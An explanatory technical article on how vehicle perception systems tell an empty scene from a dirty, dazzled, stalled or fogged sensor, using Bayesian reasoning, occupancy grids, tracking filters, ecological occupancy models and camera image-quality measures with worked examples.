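# Telling an empty scene from a failed sensor: how perception systems detect degraded or blinded inputs

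## What a report of no objects can mean

A perception system turns a machine's sensor data into a description of its surroundings. In a vehicle with automated driving functions, it consists of sensors, usually cameras, lidars (scanning laser rangefinders) and radars, and an object detector. The detector is a program, today mostly a trained neural network, that lists the vehicles, people and other objects in view. When the list has no entries, called an empty output, the road may be clear, the sensor may be dirty, dazzled, blocked or broken, or the detector may have missed an object in good data. To tell these cases apart, engineers measure blur, exposure, contrast and noise, look for missing laser or radar echoes, and compare one sensor with another. Some systems add a monitor, which runs beside the detector and checks its input or output.

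Suppose a car with one forward camera approaches the same pedestrian crossing on four evenings. On Monday the crossing is empty and the detector lists no objects. On Tuesday a woman is crossing, but mud on the lens covers the part of the picture where she would appear. On Wednesday she is crossing with the low sun behind her, which drives the pixels around her to their maximum value (saturation), so her outline disappears in white. On Thursday the camera's software has stalled and keeps delivering a frame from a few seconds earlier, before she stepped off the kerb. The detector outputs the same empty list on all four evenings. The program that plans the car's speed receives this list, and nothing in it would trigger braking.

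### How a camera, a lidar and a radar form a measurement

A camera emits no light and relies on light from the scene. The lens focuses this light on an image sensor, where each pixel measures the amount that arrives during the exposure. An image signal processor then turns these measurements into a colour image and reduces noise. The camera outputs a full image whatever is in front of the lens. Mud produces a dark or blurred patch, low sun produces a white patch, and fog produces an even grey with little contrast. These images are all valid under the file format, and the detector processes them like any other.

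A pulsed lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time *t*, the distance to the surface is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo from an object 50 metres away arrives after about a third of a microsecond. The scanner sweeps the beam across the scene, and the echoes together form a point cloud, a set of points in space. A gap in the cloud means only that the lidar recorded no echo from that direction. The beam may have gone into open sky, struck wet asphalt or a dark surface that returned too little light, or hit dirt on the sensor's window.

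Radar works in a similar way with radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures distance, speed and direction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in sensors that observe the outside world, uses recordings from a rotating radar that divides its surroundings into 400 directions and 3,360 distance steps of about six centimetres, with an echo strength in every cell. Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the echoes from objects towards the noise level, but the grid keeps its shape and its cells still hold values. The strength of an echo also depends on the object's material. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, notes that metal gives a strong echo, while wood is almost transparent to radar.

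Weather affects cameras, lidar and radar unequally. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine them, rates camera and lidar performance in fog as poor and radar performance as high. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) also ranks radar above the other two in heavy rain, fog, snow and dust. These are summary ratings, so the range of a particular lidar in a particular fog has to be measured.

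The sensors also differ in what they deliver when their software crashes. Possenti and colleagues have published a program that inserts artificial faults into recorded data. When it simulates a crash of the driver (the software that passes on the sensor's data), the camera repeats its last good frame, the lidar delivers a point cloud with no points, and the radar delivers a frame of zeros. These are modelling choices, and the program can also make the lidar and radar repeat an old frame, but they show why one check cannot serve all three sensors. A completely empty point cloud is easy to notice because even a deserted road normally returns laser echoes from the ground. A repeated camera frame can be sharp, well exposed and full of detail, so only its timestamp or its exact match with the previous frame reveals the fault.

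### From sensor data to a list of objects

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps for a detector that finds runways in aerial images. The network first proposes candidate boxes, possibly thousands per image. Each box has an objectness score between 0 and 1, for the presence of any object, and a probability for each class of object. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. Many boxes lie over the same object, so the program keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once. Finally, the program discards every box whose confidence score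 falls below a threshold, τ.

If the remaining candidates have scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the output is the set of candidates with *s*ᵢ ≥ τ. It is empty exactly when the highest score is below τ.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small face-detection example with the last two steps in reverse order. Sixty candidates pass the threshold, and non-maximum suppression reduces them to two, both on or close to a true face. The threshold is the 97.5th percentile of all scores in the image, so some candidates are bound to pass. Detectors in use generally apply a fixed threshold instead, so it is possible that no candidate passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection in Compact Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes 0.5 as a common choice and explains that low-scoring candidates are more often wrong, so a detector that kept them would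 report many objects that do not exist.

The score expresses only the evidence for an object, so neither a bare stretch of road nor a uniformly grey image gives a candidate above τ. The output format includes boxes, classes and scores, but normally has no separate value for "could not see". Zouzou and colleagues also warn that the confidence score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee. If the list is empty after the threshold step, it contains no score to check.

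### The states behind an empty output

A report of no objects is correct when the scene is empty. In the other cases, an object is present, but the system lost the information about it. These cases differ in where that loss occurred.

A report of no objects can mean that an object is hidden from the sensor. If a child is behind a parked van, no light from the child reaches the camera, so even a perfect camera and detector would report nothing. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of systems that move or adjust their cameras, notes that a hidden target may require a new viewpoint, while a distant one may require a narrower field of view or higher resolution. Sometimes every viewpoint within reach is blocked. A detector can also miss an object that is only partly hidden. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 25 miles per hour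 in which a person partly covered a stop sign at a distance of 13 metres, little more than a second's travel. The test produced a "consensus on non-detection", which the paper classes as a systemic failure.

A degraded input carries some information about the scene, but less than the detector needs. Typical examples are light fog, a thin film of water on the lens and a noisy night image. Whether an input counts as degraded depends partly on the detector, since a hazy picture that is inadequate for one network may be adequate for another that was trained on more haze. A blinded sensor delivers no usable information from all or part of its view. In the Tuesday example, mud blinds one region of the camera's view while the rest of the picture stays good, so an average over the whole image can look normal. Thursday's stalled camera is blind in a different sense, because its picture shows a past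 scene instead of the present one.

Similar symptoms can have different causes, so *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) treats poor visibility, occlusion and glare as separate factors and traces them to sources such as the car's own camera, the sun or the vehicle the system is meant to detect.

The remaining possibility is detector error on good data, which inspecting the sensor will not reveal. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, demonstrated this error with COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. They took images with a single marked object, kept the object's appearance and replaced the background with a photograph of another place. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90% to 227% compared with the original images, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly reported fewer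 objects and seldom mistook the marked object for something else.

The researchers report the same dependence on context in unaltered COCO photographs, where they sorted 36,335 objects by how usual their surroundings were, so crude cutting and pasting does not seem to be the cause. When the network misses an object, it often seems to have formed no valid candidate at all, and in that case a lower score threshold recovers little. They found that candidates scoring just under the threshold (0.25 in these tests) did not account for most of the misses.

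### A fault, or a limit with nothing broken

Safety engineers divide the causes differently, using a distinction set by two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. A fault may produce an error, which is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, which is the end of the intended behaviour. For example, a crack in a camera lens is a fault. It scatters light onto the wrong pixels, which produces an error, and the camera fails when it no longer delivers images fit for their purpose.

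Fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera without any fault in the camera, even when the lens is intact and every pixel correctly measures the light that reaches it. Fog also weakens a lidar's echoes. In the fog formula of Possenti and colleagues, the share of light that remains after travelling to an object at distance *r* and back is exp(−2σ*r*), where the fog density σ is 3.912/*V* and *V* is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, an echo from 50 metres away returns at about 2% of its clear-air strength. (They use the formula to grade simulated fog, not to predict a lidar's range.) ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, including performance insufficiencies, in which equipment works as built but is not good enough for the conditions.

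Possenti and colleagues sort sensor problems into five classes by cause. They place fog, mud and low sun under ISO 21448, and a cracked lens and a stalled data stream under ISO 26262. They call the assignment indicative, and some cases belong under both standards, such as a crack that lets in moisture, which then condenses inside the lens. A workshop can replace a cracked lens, but the vehicle has to recognise fog and slow down, or the manufacturer has to exclude fog from the conditions in which the function may operate. A self-test of voltages, memory and timing will pass in dense fog, because every component is working. Such a test at the start of a journey can also miss an intermittent fault. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a shared vocabulary for automated vehicles, explains that an intermittent fault comes and goes, for instance when a part is close to breaking down.

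### Counting the errors

Detectors and monitors each make two kinds of mistake, and the names are easy to confuse. A missed detection, or false negative, is an object within range that the detector doesn't list. A false positive is a box the detector reports with no matching object. A false alarm is a monitor's warning when the sensor and detector are working adequately. Testers usually require a matching box to have the right class and an IoU above some value, often 0.5. A box of the correct size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5.

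Suppose 1,000 test frames contain 500 pedestrians, and the detector misses 100 of them, each in a different frame. A monitor should warn about exactly those 100 frames.

| Invented counts | Detector (pedestrians) | Monitor (frames) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct report or warning (true positive) | 400 | 70 |
| Wrong report or warning (false positive) | 25 | 45 |
| Omission (false negative) | 100 | 30 |
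| Correctly no report or warning (true negative) | no natural count | 855 |

Precision is the share of reports that are right, which for the detector is 400 of 425, or 94%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, which is 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to report that trigger a report anyway. For the monitor it is 45 of 900, or 5%. For the detector it has no obvious value, because nobody can count all the places where there was no pedestrian and the detector drew no box. A low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. In the example, 45 of the monitor's 115 warnings are false because good frames outnumber bad ones nine to one.

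Recall matters for an empty output, while precision does not apply because there are no reports to be right or wrong. Recall can be low even when the cameras work. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on COCO photographs with 10,777 marked persons. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 64.3% of them and missed about 3,850. This is not the rate of wrongly empty lists, since many photographs with a missed person will also have shown people the detector found. The photographs were also everyday snapshots, not road scenes. Recall estimates the detection probability, the chance that the detector reports an object that is present, only for conditions like those of the test. Calculating it also requires someone to mark the objects beforehand, so a car cannot calculate it for the scene it is driving through.

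The evidence on when to trust a report of no objects comes from probability theory, laboratory measurements of sensors, labelled images, deliberately degraded data and tests of monitors. It also comes from records of systems in use, including the crashes that led to a US federal investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings and eye screening systems that reject poor images.

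## What probability theory says about an empty output

An empty output lowers the probability that an object is present. The size of the reduction depends on how often the system would also give an empty output with an object there. It can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The calculation treats the sensor's health as a hidden variable, one that affects the output but that the system does not observe directly.

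### One empty frame

In an example with invented figures, a stretch of road has an object on it 10% of the time. When the sensor is healthy, the detector has a 95% chance of reporting an object that is present. The sensor is blinded 1% of the time, whether or not the road is clear, and the detector then reports nothing. The detector never reports an object that isn't there.

Write π for the probability of an object before the frame arrives (0.10), *d* for the detection probability with a healthy sensor (0.95) and *b* for the probability of blindness (0.01). If an object is present, the output can be empty for two reasons. Either the sensor is healthy and the detector misses the object, with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) = 0.0495, or the sensor is blinded, with probability *b* = 0.01. The total probability of a miss, *m*, is therefore 0.0595. If no object is present, the output is always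 empty. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(object | empty output) = π × *m* / (π × *m* + 1 − π) = 0.00595 / 0.90595 ≈ 0.66%

A single empty frame thus cuts the probability of an object from 10% to about 0.7%. Blindness contributes only a sixth of *m*, so it matters little at this stage. If the sensor were certain to be healthy, the probability would be 0.55%.

If a separate check has shown that the sensor is blinded, *m* equals 1 and the formula returns π, so the probability of an object stays at 10%. The empty output carries no information about the road because a blinded sensor would produce it whether or not an object was there.

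### Ten empty frames

Suppose the next nine frames are empty too, while the object (if there is one) stays in place and the sensor's health does not change. If a healthy system misses the object independently in each frame, the probability of ten misses in a row is (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)¹⁰ + *b*. The first term is about one in ten trillion, so the total is almost exactly *b*. The probability that an object is present falls to 0.11% after three empty frames and stays there.

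This floor is π × *b* / (π × *b* + 1 − π). It does not depend on the detection probability *d*, so more frames or a better detector cannot lower it, and only evidence about the sensor's health can.

Real misses are seldom independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records ten frames in a third of a second, and a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge looks much the same in all of them. Zlotnikov and colleagues' experiments with replaced backgrounds also suggest that a miss caused by the surroundings will probably last until the surroundings change. However, they used still photographs, so their results do not show how long a miss lasts in video.

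Suppose the 5% of objects that a healthy system misses in a single frame consists of 4% that the detector cannot find in that setting, however many frames it receives, and 1% that it misses by chance. If an object is present, the probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.0496. After ten empty frames, the probability that an object is present falls only to 0.55%.

| Assumption | After 1 empty frame | After 10 empty frames |
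|---|---:|---:|
| Healthy system misses independently | 0.66% | 0.11% |
| Four-fifths of its misses persist | 0.66% | 0.55% |
| All of its misses persist | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Sensor certain to be blinded | 10% | 10% |

The same holds for any hidden condition, such as fog, clothing or distance, that changes the detection probability *d* from one encounter to the next. The probability of *n* misses is the average of (1 − *d*)ⁿ over those conditions, which is never smaller than the average miss rate raised to the power *n*. Taking a recall of 95% from a test on single images and raising the 5% miss rate to the power *n* therefore tends to overestimate how strongly a run of empty frames indicates an empty scene. The calculation should instead use the share of encounters in which the detector missed the object in every frame.

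### From silence to blindness

The same evidence also bears on the sensor. After *n* empty frames of one scene, with independent misses, the probability of blindness is:

P(blinded | *n* empty frames) = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − π + π(1 − *d*)ⁿ))

At a city junction with an object in view 99% of the time, ten empty frames raise the probability that the sensor is blind from 1% to about 50%, because a clear junction is as rare there as a blinded sensor. The probability that an object is present is then also about 50%. On the road from the first example, where π is 10%, the same ten frames raise the probability of blindness only from 1% to 1.1%.

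Ten frames of one scene count as a single observation of whether that scene is empty, so separate scenes provide more evidence. If the sensor's condition stays the same, one empty frame from each of two unrelated scenes at busy junctions brings the probability of blindness to about 74%. On the quiet road, it takes about 46 such scenes to reach 50%. A car on an empty motorway at night could travel a long way before its empty output suggested a fault. The calculation does not cover intermittent faults.

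### Reference targets

An engineer can make a scene artificially busy by placing a reference target in view that the sensor should always detect. Suppose a healthy system detects the target in 99% of frames and a blinded one never does. If the system detects the target and nothing else, it can't be completely blind. The probability that another object is present is then 0.55% after one frame, and the floor at 0.11% disappears, although a healthy system can still miss an object persistently.

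If the target is missing as well, the probability of blindness rises to about 53%, and the probability of an object is 5.5% instead of 0.66%, so the empty output is much less reassuring. Safety laser scanners, which stop machines when a person comes too close, use a reference contour such as a wall in the same way.

A detected target shows only that the system can detect that target. In the earlier fog example, a lidar echo from 50 metres away kept 2% of its clear-air strength. By the same formula, an echo from a post 5 metres away keeps about 68%, so the system can detect the post but may miss a pedestrian at 50 metres. Dirt on the lens causes a similar error when it blocks the view of the pedestrian but not of the target. If half of all blindness is partial in this way, detecting the target lowers the floor only from 0.11% to 0.06%. A target is therefore most useful when it is as distant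 and faint as the objects that matter and in the same part of the view.

Even a well-placed target can't show that a camera is repeating an old frame, because the target is in the old frame too. A light that blinks in a known pattern would reveal this fault.

### Free and unknown space in occupancy grids

Robotics has long used occupancy grids to distinguish space that appears empty from space that no sensor has observed. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and stores how likely each one is to be occupied. *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1984) describes one built for Neptune, a mobile robot with a ring of 24 ultrasonic rangefinders. Every cell starts as unknown. When an echo returns, the program calculates the distance to the object and marks the part of the beam before it as probably empty and the arc at that distance as occupied somewhere.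 Cells beyond the arc keep their earlier value, so a cell that no beam has reached stays unknown.

Each new reading strengthens the evidence for emptiness. If a cell has an emptiness score *E* and a new reading contributes *e*, the score becomes *E* + *e* − *E* × *e*. Ten readings of 0.3 raise a cell's score from 0 to 0.97. This rule treats the readings as independent evidence, so it counts a cause common to all ten readings ten times, the same weakness as in the example of the ten empty frames. Moravec and Elfes reduce the problem by averaging repeated readings that one rangefinder takes from the same position.

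They also had to handle false readings of empty space. A smooth wall at an angle can deflect the sound away from the robot, and the resulting reading is often close to the sensor's maximum range. If the program accepted that reading, it would mark the wall and the space behind it as empty. It therefore discards readings above a limit set slightly below the maximum, which somewhat shortens the robot's range. It turns this filter off in very large open spaces, which it identifies from the whole set of distances.

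Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, gives the method a Bayesian basis. Each cell starts with a 1/2 probability of being occupied. When an ideal sensor measures a distance *r*, the probability drops to 0 for cells closer than *r*, rises to 1 for the cell at *r*, and stays at 1/2 for the cells behind it. For real sensors, Elfes includes a detection probability that depends on distance, which he obtained from calibration experiments. To combine the estimates *P*₁ and *P*₂ from two sensors, he uses *P*₁*P*₂ / (*P*₁*P*₂ + (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)). Two estimates of 10% give about 1.2%, while an estimate of 1/2 leaves the other sensor's estimate unchanged. A system that recognises a blinded sensor can therefore enter 1/2 for the cells it covers, so that the sensor doesn't affect the combined estimate.

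The method cannot by itself detect that a sensor is blinded. Its detection probabilities come from a working sensor, and dirt on the window makes them wrong. The formula for two sensors assumes that they err independently, which is false when the same fog weakens both. Elfes also treats the cells as independent, because a grid of *m* by *m* cells has 2 to the power *m*² possible configurations, too many to compare. The basic update carries each cell's old value forward without allowing for change. If someone steps into a cell that many readings have marked as free, new readings have to outweigh the old ones before the cell counts as occupied.

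### Negative information in target tracking

A tracking program follows objects from one measurement to the next, and it can also learn from a detection that fails to arrive. LeGrand and Ferrari (2022), in *Split Happens!*, describe the absence of detections as negative information: it suggests that the object may be outside the sensor's field of view. They use a Bernoulli filter, which tracks a single object that may or may not exist. The filter stores a probability of existence, *r*, and a spread of probability over the object's possible positions. After an empty output it replaces *r* with:

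*r* × (1 − Δ) / (1 − *r* × Δ)

Here Δ is the detection probability averaged over the object's possible locations. This is the earlier formula in other symbols, so *r* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.99 × 0.95 give 0.66%. When Δ is 0, *r* does not change.

The filter also revises its estimate of where an object is. Suppose a pedestrian certainly exists and is either in view, with a probability of 80%, or behind a van, with a probability of 20%. With the combined miss rate of 0.0595, an empty output lowers the probability that the pedestrian is in view to 19% and raises the probability that the pedestrian is behind the van to 81%. In one demonstration, LeGrand and Ferrari set the detection probability inside the field of view to exactly 1, for simplicity. With that setting, one empty output would move all of the probability behind the van. If the camera was blinded, the correct probabilities would still be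 80% and 20%.

Researchers differ in how they treat the area out of view. *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2013), on robots that search for objects, leaves the probability that the target is outside the field of view unchanged after a non-detection. All the probability removed from the visible area goes to the possibility that the target does not exist. Bayes' rule would divide it between the target being out of view and not existing, in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so the paper's rule gives less weight to hidden objects. Both rules require information about which areas a vehicle's sensors cover, so *Data Fusion considering ‘Negative’ Information for Cooperative Vehicles* (Tischler and Vogt, 2007) combines tracking with a grid map of visibility.

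The detection probability also varies within the field of view. *Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements* (Zetterqvist, Gustafsson and Hendeby, 2026) calculates it from the signal strength expected at each position, the noise and the detection threshold. In one example, the expected signal is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, which gives a detection probability of about 76%. If distance halves the signal, the probability falls to 50%, and an empty output becomes weaker evidence that nothing is there. In a simulation with four directional sensors that measure signal strength, a combined measure of position errors, missed targets and false targets was 62.4% lower with this filter than with one that used a fixed detection probability. However, the simulated filter used an accurate threshold, and its model does not include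 the signal loss that a dirty sensor would cause.

Their model also shows when the "no false positives" assumption in the road example is harmless. False detections arrive at random, on average λ per frame, so the probability that a frame contains none is *e*^(−λ). This factor multiplies the probability of an empty output both with and without an object, so it cancels when the two cases are compared. If blindness also stops the false detections, the factor does not cancel when a working sensor is compared with a blinded one, and the absence of false detections becomes evidence of blindness. With one false detection in ten frames on average, ten empty frames on the quiet road raise the probability of blindness to about 3%, against 1.1% for a detector without false detections.

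Lowering the detection probability slightly to account for blindness, as in the calculation with Δ above, works for only one frame. Over ten frames, the filter would treat blindness in each frame as independent and drive the probability that an object exists below one in a trillion, instead of stopping at 0.11%. Bernoulli filters include a small probability that a new object appears at each step, which keeps *r* above zero, but this represents new arrivals and doesn't account for a dirty lens. To preserve the 0.11% floor, the filter must track the sensor's health from frame to frame as a second unknown. Zetterqvist and colleagues cite filters that come closer to this by estimating the detection probability during operation.

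### Site-occupancy models in ecology

Ecologists meet the same problem when they visit a pond and hear no toads. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, estimate two quantities together: ψ, the probability that a species is present at a site, and *p*, the probability that a visitor detects it there on a given visit. For a site with no detection in five visits, the model gives the probability

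ψ(1 − *p*)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

when *p* is constant. The first term covers a species that is present but missed every time, and the second covers a species that is absent. One such site cannot separate the two. The sites with at least one detection make the separation possible, because the species must have been there on the silent visits as well. Those visits are certain misses, and they yield an estimate of *p* for all the sites.

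MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to records from volunteers who listened for three minutes after sundown at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of the 29 sites analyzed, or 34%. The estimated share of sites that toads occupied was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, a small frog, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers heard them.

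In simulations, the method's estimates were largely free of bias with at least five visits and a detection probability of 0.3 or more. With two visits, they were reasonable only when the detection probability was at least 0.5. When the detection probability is below about 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, the model has difficulty distinguishing real absence from repeated misses and can wrongly estimate that the species is present almost everywhere.

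The model assumes that the species neither arrives nor leaves during the survey, that detections at different sites are independent, and that nobody reports a species that is absent. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* presents a later version that estimates how sites gain and lose a species. Miller (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, addresses false reports, which undermine the method because a detection no longer proves that the species is present. MacKenzie and colleagues did not solve the problem of detection probabilities that vary between sites for unknown reasons. A pedestrian who is hard to see in every frame poses a similar problem for a perception system.

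Persistent blindness is harder to correct for. Suppose automatic recorders replace the volunteers, and a fraction *b* of the recorders is dead on every visit. An occupied site with a dead recorder produces the same row of zeros as an empty site, so the model would estimate ψ(1 − *b*) instead of ψ. With toads at half the sites and 10% of the recorders dead, the estimate would approach 45%, and more visits would make that wrong figure look more precise. Similarly, a vehicle that has only its detector's output cannot distinguish a persistently blind sensor from an empty scene.

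The model allows the detection probability to depend on conditions during a visit, such as air temperature. MacKenzie and colleagues require that the observer be able to measure any condition that changes over time independently of detection. A volunteer can read a thermometer whether or not a toad calls. Similarly, a camera system can measure an image's contrast or blur even when the list of objects is empty.

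## Measuring camera image quality: blur, exposure, contrast and noise

A frame from a vehicle camera contains a million or more brightness values, and a program can calculate statistics from them even when the detector finds no objects. The usual statistics describe blur, exposure, contrast and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the size of the signal divided by the size of its random variation. All of them depend on the scene as well as the camera, so a poor score can mean a dirty lens or just a scene with little in it.

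In the formulas, *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the pixel in column *x* and row *y*. In an 8-bit image, it ranges from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

### Blur

A sharp picture contains abrupt changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and blur spreads these changes out. A standard blur score starts from the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

*L*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*x*+1, *y*) + *I*(*x*−1, *y*) + *I*(*x*, *y*+1) + *I*(*x*, *y*−1) − 4*I*(*x*, *y*)

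The program calculates *L* at every pixel and takes the variance of the results. A high variance normally indicates a sharp image.

A single row of pixels, where each has only two neighbours, can show the effect. If the brightness jumps from 50 to 150 at the edge of a dark car, *L* is 100 on one side of the edge and −100 on the other, and the squares add up to 20,000. If an out-of-focus lens spreads the same edge over five steps of 20, *L* is 20 where the slope begins, −20 where it ends and zero in between. The squares then add up to 800, so the score is one twenty-fifth of what it was for the sharp edge.

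Fog can produce the same score even when the lens is in focus. If fog cuts the contrast to a fifth, the edge is still a single step, but from 140 to 160. *L* is again 20 and −20, and the squares add up to 800.

A program can tell a defocused lens from fog by the width of an edge, measured as the distance over which the brightness climbs from 10% to 90% of the full step. Imatest's *Sharpness*, a guide from a maker of camera test software, calls this kind of measurement the rise distance. In the example, it is four pixels for the defocused lens and less than one for the fog. The method works only on an edge that is sharp in reality, since the border of a cloud looks wide through any lens. A bare wall may have no edge to measure.

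Gravel, leaves and brickwork raise the variance of the Laplacian. Noise raises it too, which makes the sharpness score misleading at night. If noise with a standard deviation of *s* affects each pixel independently, it adds 20*s*² to the variance, because the squares of the formula's coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1 and −4) add up to 20. Noise with a standard deviation of five grey levels therefore adds 500, so a noisy image of a featureless scene can score as sharp.

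Movement lowers an image's sharpness score. If an object crosses the image at 300 pixels per second and the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the object blurs across six pixels. A parked car in the same frame may stay sharp.

### Exposure

A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value. The simplest exposure scores come from its two ends and are the share of pixels at or near the maximum and the share at or near zero. Low sun raises the share of saturated pixels, but so does a snowfield or a white lorry close ahead. Mud on the lens raises the share of black pixels, as does a night sky.

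Even a small white patch can hide an important object. A patch 100 pixels wide and 200 high covers only 2% of a one-million-pixel frame, but it could hide a whole pedestrian.

The program should count saturated pixels in the raw sensor data, because the image signal processor may convert a saturated value to a grey below 255. Feeding raw data to the detector, which Tesla says it does and calls "photon counting", avoids losses in the processor but cannot recover detail lost to saturation on the sensor.

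Most cameras also automatically adjust the exposure time and the gain (the amplification of the signal) to keep the picture at a medium brightness, and they can send both settings along with the frame. These settings contain information about the scene's brightness that the finished picture has lost. For example, two frames may look equally bright even though the camera took one at 1/2,000 of a second with a gain of 1 and the other at 1/30 of a second with a gain of 16. The second scene delivered only about a thousandth as much light.

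If the exposure time and gain are at their upper limits and the picture is still dark, either the scene is too dark for the camera or something is covering the lens. At noon on an open road, a covered lens is far more likely. In an unlit garage, it is impossible to tell which from the settings alone. If both settings are at their lower limits and the picture is still white, the sun or another strong light is probably shining into the lens.

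### Contrast

The usual contrast score for a whole frame is the standard deviation of its grey values, which is a poor guide to whether an object stands out. A bright sky above a dark road gives a high standard deviation even if a pedestrian in a dark coat is indistinguishable from the hedge behind them.

For an object against its background, engineers compare two luminances, the amounts of light that two surfaces send towards the camera. Imatest's *Contrast Detection Probability* gives two common formulas:

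Michelson contrast = (*L*max − *L*min) / (*L*max + *L*min)

Weber contrast = (*L*max − *L*min) / *L*min

If an object has a luminance of 120 and its background has a luminance of 100, the Michelson contrast is 20/220, or 9.1%, and the Weber contrast is 20/100, or 20%. Sunlight on a dusty windscreen might add 1,000 to both, raising them to 1,120 and 1,100. The difference is still 20, but the Michelson contrast falls to 20/2,220, or 0.9%, and the Weber contrast falls to 20/1,100, or 1.8%. This can happen without saturating any pixels, so an exposure check can pass even when the object has disappeared from the image.

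Engineers call this stray light veiling glare. An IEEE white paper on automotive cameras (2018) shows two frames taken milliseconds apart as a car entered a tunnel. In the first, sunlit dust on the windscreen almost hides the car ahead. In the second, the tunnel blocks the sun and the car ahead is clearly visible through the same dirty glass.

Fog lowers contrast by adding scattered light and weakening the light from the object. Fresh snow under an overcast sky also gives a low-contrast image, even when the lens is clean and the air is clear.

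The formulas assume that pixel values are proportional to luminance. Automotive cameras often break this assumption because they combine bright and dark exposures into one high-dynamic-range image, then brighten or darken different regions by different amounts (local tone mapping). According to IEEE, the usual laboratory correction for a non-linear response does not work for such cameras in high-contrast scenes. Tone mapping can also make a faint difference look large without adding any information about the object.

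### Signal-to-noise ratio

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel converts some of them into electrons, and if it collects *N* electrons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √*N*. This variation is shot noise. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of *r* electrons, so:

SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

A pixel that collects 10,000 photoelectrons has a shot noise of 100 and therefore an SNR of 100. A pixel that collects 100 photoelectrons and has a read noise of 5 has an SNR of 100/√125, or about 8.9, which is roughly an eleventh of the first pixel's SNR.

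To estimate the SNR of a live frame, a program can take a patch that should be uniform and divide its mean by its standard deviation. If the patch contains gravel, the texture of the stones counts as noise. The program can instead estimate the noise by subtracting two successive frames and dividing the standard deviation of the difference by √2, but then motion counts as noise.

Processing inside the camera causes further errors. Noise reduction smooths the picture and raises the measured SNR but erases faint detail. Image Engineering, a German maker of camera test equipment, notes that images combining several exposures can also have a poor SNR in the mid tones, so a camera can have enough light and still produce a noisy band of greys.

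Glare can increase the SNR. Suppose each unit of luminance in the windscreen example yields 10 photoelectrons and read noise is negligible. Without stray light, the brighter surface produces 1,200 electrons and an SNR of 35. With stray light, it produces 11,200 electrons and an SNR of 106. The difference between the two surfaces stays at 200 electrons, but the noise in that difference grows from 47 to 149 electrons, so the difference falls from 4.3 times the noise to 1.3 times. A monitor that checked only the SNR would report an improvement even though the object had become harder to detect.

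### Four scenes that score as blurred

A blank wall, a night sky, fog and a defocused lens can all produce a low variance of the Laplacian, which is used as a blur score. Of these, only the fog and the lens reduce what a detector could find in that direction, and only the lens needs repair. A system needs information besides the blur score to tell them apart.

| Cause of the low score | Exposure time and gain | Edge of the car's own bonnet | As the car drives on |
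|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | Normal | Usual width and contrast | Wall leaves the view |
| Night sky | At or near their upper limits | Usual width if a lamp lights it | Lamps and signs appear |
| Fog by day | Normal | Usual width and contrast | Objects emerge only at short range |
| Defocused lens | Normal | Width has changed | Blur stays |

The bonnet serves as a reference target. Even a new camera may show the bonnet's edge as slightly soft if it is focused on distant traffic, so the program has to compare the edge's width in the image with its usual width. If the focus drifts towards nearby objects, the bonnet becomes sharper while the road becomes blurred. Like the nearby post in the earlier example, the bonnet can also look sharp in fog that hides a distant pedestrian.

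Dirt on the lens is easier to identify when the car is moving, because trees, markings and other vehicles pass across the image while the dirt stays at the same pixels. A program can track the brightness and fine detail in each part of the picture over time and flag the parts that hardly change. Fine detail is the better measure, because a water drop lets light through and its brightness still changes with the scene. The program has to ignore the bonnet, which is also fixed in the image, and it can mistake clear sky or smooth tarmac on a straight motorway for dirt. This method also doesn't work while the car is stationary.

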